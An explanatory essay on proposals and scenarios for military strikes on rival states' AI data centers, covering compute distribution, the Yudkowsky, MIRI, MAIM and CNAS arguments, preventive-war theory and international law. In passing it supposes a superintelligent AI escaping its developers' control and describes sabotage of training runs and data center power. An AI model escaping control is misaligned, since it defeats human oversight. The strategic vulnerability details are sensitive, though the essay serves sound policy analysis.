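# Military Strikes on a Rival State's AI Data Centers

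## The physical basis of frontier AI

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the specialized chips on which companies create and run artificial intelligence. Some analysts propose that a state should prepare to destroy a rival's AI data centers, and others predict that a state will do so. Iran already hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Could a state gain by bombing a rival's AI data centers, and at what risk?

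The case for a kinetic strike (a physical attack rather than a cyberattack) depends on several claims. The attacker must have a reason to strike. Destroying computers must deprive the rival of a capability, or at least delay it. The attacker must be able to find and reach the right buildings, and the war that follows must stay small enough to leave the attacker better off than before. Each claim depends partly on what frontier AI physically consists of, where the equipment is, and how quickly its owners could replace it.

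### Models, weights and chips

An AI model that writes text or software is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on its weights, a file that can hold a trillion numbers or more. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. In late 2026, the leading ones come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Developers produce the weights in a training run. Chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data, compare the model's predictions with that data, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would keep a single H100 busy for 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or some 3,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s could finish in under two weeks at full speed, or in a month or more at the speeds real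 systems reach. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is a reason to put them close together.

So many chips need a great deal of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 systems, reports that the largest in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about the same as a portable electric heater running continuously.

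Inference means running the finished model to do work. A single request occupies only a small group of chips for a short time, so operators can spread inference over many sites. Inference still takes a lot of hardware in total, because many people and programs use a model at once. The same campus can often handle both training and inference, so outsiders can't assume that a given site is devoted to one training run.

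A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies that file has the model. The compute (the chips and the data centers that house them) fills buildings and cannot be carried away. A bomb can destroy those buildings, but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Inside an AI campus

A data center looks like a plain warehouse from outside. Its servers sit in steel cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in long rooms called data halls. AI halls differ from others in how much power each rack draws, which Vogt and Kollars put at more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers. Many older buildings therefore cannot take AI hardware without a costly refit. Fast cables connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one computation.

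Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a cooling system has to run whenever they do. Water or another coolant carries the heat out of the halls to chillers and cooling towers on the roof or beside the building. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project on the defense of US AI infrastructure, says a medium-sized site uses about 110 million gallons of cooling water a year. The largest sites can use up to 5 million gallons a day.

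Electricity arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage before the power reaches the halls. If the grid fails, batteries briefly carry the load until backup generators start. Some planned campuses include their own power stations. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to its users and to other data centers. Industrial control systems run the pumps, power distribution and fire suppression.

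Published sizes of data centers usually refer to IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a research organization whose databases supply most of the public figures on the subject, estimates a facility's peak demand by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. A campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT power may need 1,200 to 1,400 megawatts from the grid or its own power plant.

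Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the buildings, land, cooling and electrical equipment make up the other $14 billion. An owner who lost a campus would have to pay for a new one and obtain several hundred thousand advanced chips from an industry that already cannot meet demand.

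### The chain behind the campus

An AI chip has three main inputs, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks separately. A semiconductor factory, or fab, makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Memory manufacturers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the die fast enough to keep it working. An advanced packaging plant then joins the die and memory into one unit. Companies such as Nvidia design chips and have other companies manufacture them.

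Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has its own AI chip production, led by Huawei, but on a far smaller scale. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign memory.

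Analysts differ on what most limits the AI buildout. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) calls chip production a binding constraint, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The American Security Project puts electricity first and reports that, as of May 2026, about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill. These views can both be right, because chip supply limits how much compute the world can add in a year and power supply limits which sites can take it.

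The largest AI data centers are built quickly by the standards of heavy industry. They go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, which draws on satellite images and permits.

### How much compute there is, and where

The largest AI campus now exceeds a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and the Abilene site of OpenAI's Stargate project with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By 2028 the largest planned site, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to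 fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. The record was about 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that it has doubled about every seven months. The record for power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt.

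Even a site of that size holds a small share of the world's AI compute. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, the largest campus in the world now has about 3 percent of the total. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database together account for an estimated 44 percent.

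Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a customs-based estimate that about 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the paper. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of its chips are weaker models.

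Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows how much the weaker chips matter. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026) estimates the campus's IT power at up to 286 megawatts, about 30 percent of Colossus 2's. Its working chips, however, amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of Colossus 2's total. A little of the difference arises because one of the four AI buildings was not yet running, but most of it comes from the hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times.

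China's national share is just as uncertain, and it depends on what is counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Given a world total of 15 million, those chips would add 2 to 11 percentage points to China's share. A fair range for that date is therefore about 7 to 16 percent, which includes the customs-based estimate of 10 percent.

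Chinese developers also rent chips in foreign data centers, which an attack on Chinese territory would not damage. This remote access gives them the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized by the Russian trade publication ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If the 2026 figure is right, rented compute is large relative to all the compute inside China.

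### National power and the Chinese lag

Governments treat frontier AI as a matter of national power because models that write software and do research for companies can also do so for armed forces and intelligence services, and because a country with more compute can run more copies of them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data center construction a national security imperative. China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and attack, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes.

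The United States has a short lead over China in AI models. Brookings puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay for the Hoover Institution, puts them six to nine months behind. The American lead in compute is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times. Parrack considers compute the real American advantage and expects it to matter more as AI improves, because the same chips will then run more AI researchers, more simultaneous experiments, and more AI workers across the economy and the military.

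## Proposals and scenarios in which states strike data centers

A government that expects compute to decide the AI race may come to see its rival's data centers as targets. Analysts have discussed strikes on data centers in print since at least 2023. Some worry that a rival will use very powerful AI to dominate other countries. Others worry that whoever builds it will lose control of it, which would make the data center dangerous no matter who owned it. A few analysts recommend that states be ready to bomb data centers. Others predict that states might do so, and some ask governments to study the question.

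### Enforcing a worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known proposal for striking data centers in *Time* in March 2023. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A week earlier, an open letter had asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He expects a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone on Earth if developers built it with anything like present methods.

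His article therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large chip clusters and track every new chip sold. They would also cap the compute anyone could use in a training run and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

Yudkowsky wrote that, to enforce the moratorium, states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also said that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. In a later addendum, he argued that any effective treaty may ultimately depend on sanctions or war, and that its supporters should admit this.

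Yudkowsky recommends strikes only by countries that have already given up large training runs themselves. He wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and he opposes a country bombing its rival while continuing its own training. The main difficulty with the proposal is that the target may be a country that never signed any agreement. Its government would probably regard what Yudkowsky considers enforcement of a rule as an attack by foreign powers.

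MIRI later put the idea into treaty language. One draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published another in November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The book's draft gives each party the right to take "protective actions" against any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort, so parties must first try measures such as trade restrictions, except in an emergency, and any force must be necessary and proportionate.

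MIRI's limits are very low by the standards of current AI. They prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in a rack or two and would take about two years at full speed to reach the prohibited level. A gigawatt campus would be an obvious violation, but a violator could also spread a few hundred chips across ordinary buildings. Inspectors and spies would have to find those chips before a state could bomb them.

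### Stopping a rival from getting there first

Other authors imagine strikes without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a condition its authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt was the chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

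Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state has a motive to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. The rival could dominate every other country if it keeps control of the superintelligence, or cause a catastrophe for everyone if it loses control. Because the rival knows that other states have this motive, it has a reason not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

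The sabotage follows an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures. A state starts by spying on its rival's projects. It then moves to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply. If all this failed, some leaders might contemplate kinetic attacks on data centers. The ladder then extends to wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

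The three authors call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect quieter methods to work. They still advise governments to put AI data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Their position is best read as a prediction about how states will behave, with advice on keeping that behavior stable. They do not call for any particular country to bomb another.

Summaries of the argument can overstate how likely force is. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates it as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by cyberattack or even by kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure. This describes the logic fairly but omits how unlikely the argument's original proponents think kinetic strikes are. Whether such threats would restrain anyone is also disputed.

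In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes considers a more specific case, in which China is about to overtake the United States. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps run Indo-Pacific research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published the paper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that it is imminent or already here, without predicting when it will arrive, and works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it.

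His summary ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, none of which mentions bombing. One is to hold an exercise exploring "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and better ways to track the inputs and performance of frontier systems.

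Stokes writes that China could overcome the American lead with a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. He says the US government should then consider intervening with diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures. The kinetic measures include strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, as well as preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would need to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and to consider the risk of a general war.

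Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the former official, Stokes: "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But Stokes writes that bombing them would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes his warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

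At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to that of policymakers in the early nuclear age, who had to learn the science of the weapons and work out policy from it.

He describes a strike as a contingency to study. He wants the government to be able to decide whether to carry one out, but he doesn't say that it should. However, an agency that has settled which evidence would justify an attack and which buildings it would hit has already done much of the planning for one.

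Some of Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If he is right, a strike would risk war to prevent an advantage that may never come. He also warns that AGI may not emerge at a single, observable moment, so American officials might never get a clear signal to act.

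His phases apply whichever country is ahead. In a passage Wilkins quotes, Stokes says a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but in late 2026 China is behind, so the same reasoning gives Beijing a motive to attack American data centers. MAIM has the same implication.

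### How the press reported Stokes

Stokes, the former official, had recommended an exercise, but much of the coverage made his position sound firmer than it was. Wilkins's headline of September 4 said it was "time to consider" strikes. On the same day, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, described the strikes as a proposal. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the bombing as Stokes's own advice and did not mention the exercise.

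William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, objected that strikes on data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to hit data centers because of how China might or might not use them later. That objection applies most strongly to preventive strikes, where the attacker has to act on a guess about the future, and less to a strike on a system that is already doing serious harm.

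Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, gave the sharpest reply. According to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media, he wrote on September 5 that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against US bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he regards as its final card in any military confrontation. Hu said his purpose was to deter an attack and avoid a war.

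Neither man was speaking for his government, and official relations on AI were improving at the time. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI at their May meeting in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hu still thought Stokes worth answering because Stokes had once worked on national security in the US government. A think tank's planning exercise can therefore affect how a rival judges American intentions, even if no official adopts it.

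### What governments do in a scenario and an exercise

The theft of a frontier model is central to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. *AI 2027* describes month by month what he and his co-authors thought could plausibly happen. They do not present it as advice.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has the world's best model, Agent-2, and uses it to speed up its own research. China steals the model's weights in February 2027. The US president retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. By then, China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute into a single, heavily secured zone and cut its systems off from outside networks, so the cyberattacks do little immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and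 DeepCent begins working with the stolen model.

The theft leads to retaliation, but not to bombing. Physical strikes on Chinese data centers are discussed only later, when AI systems are doing most of the research and American officials fear losing their lead. The story has two endings, and neither country bombs the other's data centers in either one.

The failed cyberattacks suggest how a government could come to consider a strike. Isolating a data center from outside networks protects it against hackers but not missiles, and concentrating so much compute in one place makes that place a more valuable target. A president who had tried less drastic measures without success would have fewer choices left. The scenario stops short of a strike, but this is a judgment about how leaders would behave, and other forecasters could have written it differently.

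Exercises with human players offer a little more evidence. RAND, an American research organization, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants discuss a crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend what the president should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

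RAND's summary of the six runs lists no military strike among the measures that participants recommended. Participants often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies move faster, and they looked for ways to give AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They often discussed whether to believe the technical claims on either side, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

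The players disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and his colleagues found that players who believed in a strong first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response and took more seriously the options that could help American AI but reduce stability between the two countries.

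The exercise is weak evidence of what officials would do in the case Stokes has in mind. The Chinese program was a plan with a year to run, and by the second turn an American company appeared to have won, so the players never had to decide what to do about a Chinese AGI that was nearly finished. But their disagreement does show that a decision to strike would depend largely on whether leaders believe the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead for good. A president who believes this has far more reason to take risks than one who expects the other side to catch up in six months.

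### Who would strike whom

In each of these works, progress toward more powerful AI raises the possibility of a strike. Only *AI 2027* includes the theft of a model, and there the United States responds with cyberattacks. None of the works recommends bombing a data center as punishment for theft.

| Work | Kind of statement | Attacker and target | Trigger | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *Time* article | Recommendation | States in a worldwide moratorium, against a country outside it | The country builds a large cluster of chips | Prevent superintelligence everywhere |
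| MIRI's draft treaty | Recommendation, as a last resort | Any party, against any state | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | Prevent superintelligence everywhere |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Prediction, with kinetic strikes "likely unnecessary" | Any major power, against a rival | The rival races to superintelligence and lesser sabotage fails | Stop the rival from dominating others or losing control |
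| *AI 2027* | Fictional forecast, with no strike carried out | The United States, against China | China threatens the American lead | Keep the lead |
| CNAS | Contingency to study | The United States, against China | China is close to AGI or has it | Stop China from reaching or using AGI first |

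## Retaliation, preemption and prevention, and how the law treats each

A strike on a rival's data center can be retaliatory, preemptive or preventive. A retaliatory strike answers a harm already done, such as a theft. A preemptive strike tries to stop an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. A preventive strike hits the rival while it is still weaker, to avert a danger expected later.

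Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, separates preemption from prevention by motive. A state that preempts wants to strike before its adversary does, while a state that attacks preventively wants to fight sooner rather than later. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

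Hendrycks and colleagues follow Mueller's usage in calling the sabotage in their MAIM scheme preventive. But some lawyers, including Grimal and Pollard (2023), use "anticipatory" for self-defense against an imminent threat and "pre-emptive" for self-defense against one that is not imminent. A headline about a "preemptive strike" could therefore refer to either kind of threat, and much of the legal argument depends on whether the threat was imminent.

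### Four hard cases

Suppose a government learns that a rival copied its best model a year ago. Bombing the rival's data centers in response would be retaliation. If officials said the goal was to stop the rival from building on the copy, they would be arguing for prevention, and a year-old copy may no longer give the rival much advantage. If Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, an American model stolen a year ago may be no better than those China has since built itself.

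Now suppose the government discovers the theft while the rival is using the copy. A strike would be preemptive if the rival's hackers are using it to prepare an attack on the power grid within days, and preventive if the rival's researchers are using it to speed up their own work, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. The theft alone doesn't determine which kind of strike it is.

A strike on a rival that is months from superintelligence but has committed no hostile act is also preventive, because the rival has not ordered an attack and may never do so. The strike looks preemptive only because the rival is close to having the capability.

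A strike on a rival that is losing control of its AI is harder to classify. Great harm may be days away, as in preemption, but no government intends it, and the strike might help the country it hits. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, says that force should stop once the threat is gone. If the attacker went on to destroy the rest of the rival's AI industry, it would be fighting a preventive war.

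### The argument for preventive war

The argument for preventive war is much older than AI. The political scientist James Fearon gave it a well-known modern form in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The argument has three premises: power is about to shift toward the rival, the rival cannot bind itself to use its new power with restraint, and war now is better than war later.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20 percent chance next year. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting today is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the declining country, and fighting next year is worth 20 − 10 = 10.

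The rising country would promise to hand over 65 next year, because it would keep 35, while a war today is worth only 20 to it. The declining country would also gain, since it can expect only 60 from fighting now. But by next year the rising country will need to concede only 10 to keep the peace. Unless something forces the rising country to keep its promise, the declining country does better to attack now, even though both would prefer the deal and neither has misjudged the other.

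The result changes once the declining country's expected losses from war exceed 70. Attacking today then has a negative expected value, so the country does better to accept a bad bargain later. Between nuclear powers, the expected losses include some chance of losing whole cities.

#### Whether power is about to shift

People who fear a rival's AGI often expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) define this in *Demonstrating Restraint* as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They note that such an advantage may not be technically possible.

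In his paper for the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7 percent of that of the United States and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Likewise, a country that used AGI to become far richer than China still could not safely invade it.

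To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a near-perfect defense against them. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can test in the real world. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

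Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. AGI adds to a country's strength but doesn't make it care more about what is at stake.

He also objects when people assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

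Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not settle what to do about a system that is escaping control.

Leaders may also fear a shift in power that isn't coming. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that this is difficult for the US government, because AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

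#### Whether the rising side can bind itself

Patell and Guest treat the United States as the rising side and ask how it could convince a rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. They identify two main problems. The first is that a promise has to hold even after the United States becomes far more powerful, when penalties that seem large today may be trivial. The second is that a rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one, or may expect any president's intentions to change once domination becomes possible.

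Public promises do little to solve either problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage would need their cooperation less.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could work, because a real rival would be uncertain about the danger it faces. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it would put the danger at one in eight. A promise of restraint that the rival only half believes would lower this further, perhaps by enough to make war a bad choice. The promise also only needs to last until the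 time when the rival expects to catch up.

Mueller discusses a more drastic kind of reassurance, in which a country deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack. This reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter the country from misconduct. Leaving the infrastructure exposed also makes a surprise attack easier, so a country must choose between making its data centers as safe as possible and using their vulnerability to reassure others.

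#### Whether war now is better than war later

A declining country may have better choices than war now or war later. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the work and apply it more effectively. In that case, bombing American data centers would destroy something they hoped to use. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy does not depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

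Leaders don't always choose the least dangerous course. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, when desperation led the government into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. Patell and Guest warn that a government that believes its survival is at stake could accept a risk of nuclear war. In the numerical example, this corresponds to a disputed stake worth far more than 100.

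But leaders would have to be very confident of the danger before accepting that risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. According to the same paper, it is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious threshold for when a government would attack.

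*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and finds that preventive war is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash think a state is relatively more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better weapons.

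Between the United States and China, the weakest of the three premises is that war now is better than war later. A strike now would bring an immediate risk of nuclear war, while the later defeat it is meant to prevent may never happen. The other two premises are stronger, since a sudden shift in power is conceivable and promises of restraint are hard to trust.

### Why theft is the weakest reason to bomb

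The case for retaliation is weaker still. A theft leaves the owner with its own copy but shortens its lead, and that harm has already happened by the time the government finds out. Bombing would not recover the stolen copy, which may be stored in many places. It might slow the rival's future work, but then the strike must be justified as prevention.

A bombing would also be out of proportion to the theft, since copying a file kills nobody. It would probably kill some of the people working at the campus and destroy equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and it could start a war. Governments have milder ways to punish theft, such as sanctions, prosecutions and the expulsion of diplomats.

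Governments also routinely steal one another's secrets. If the US government followed CNAS's advice and prepared to steal a Chinese AGI, it would struggle to argue that stealing a model justifies an airstrike, and China could use the same argument against it.

The best argument for retaliation is that it might deter the next theft, which it can do only if the thief believes the threat. Mueller notes that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would badly hurt the state that made them. Few governments would expect a rival to risk nuclear war over a copied file. Covert thieves may also hope that nobody will identify them.

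### When a state may lawfully use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent from the state where the force is used, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense under Article 51 against an actual or imminent armed attack. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither is likely to face an authorized strike on its data centers.

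The usual test of imminence comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River and set fire to an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." He added that the response must not be unreasonable or excessive.

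Lawyers apply three requirements to a preemptive strike. The attack it is meant to stop must be imminent, force must be necessary because nothing milder would stop that attack, and the response must be proportionate to the defensive need. Some lawyers apply an even stricter rule, because Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." In 2002, the US government claimed a broader right to act even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Few other governments accepted this claim.

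Mueller summarizes the usual position that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not. Across the four cases, most strikes on data centers have little legal support.

A state might discover that a rival stole a copy of one of its AI models a year earlier. Copying a model is not an armed attack, and the copying is long over, so a strike would be an armed reprisal, meaning force used as punishment. In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the UN General Assembly said that states have a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force.

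If a state discovers that a stolen copy of its AI model is already in use, the legality of a strike depends on what the copy is being used for. Research gives no right of self-defense, but a cyberattack that kills people or destroys infrastructure on the scale of a military attack could give the victim that right. Bombing the data center running the attack might then be lawful, provided this would stop the attack and a milder measure, such as blocking the data center's network access, would not.

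**A rival months from superintelligence.** Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defense. Their conclusion rests on the difference between developing a capability and attacking with it, so it doesn't depend on how capable AI was when they wrote in 2024. They think some cyber sabotage, such as corrupting training data, could fall below the legal threshold for force, though a missile strike could not.

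AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* takes the opposing view, that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war and that sabotaging the effort is self-defense. This argument has some merit if the rival's success would leave no later chance to resist, because waiting until an attack was imminent would then be too late. But Israel made a similar argument when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The same reasoning would justify a Chinese strike on American data centers today, since the United States is ahead.

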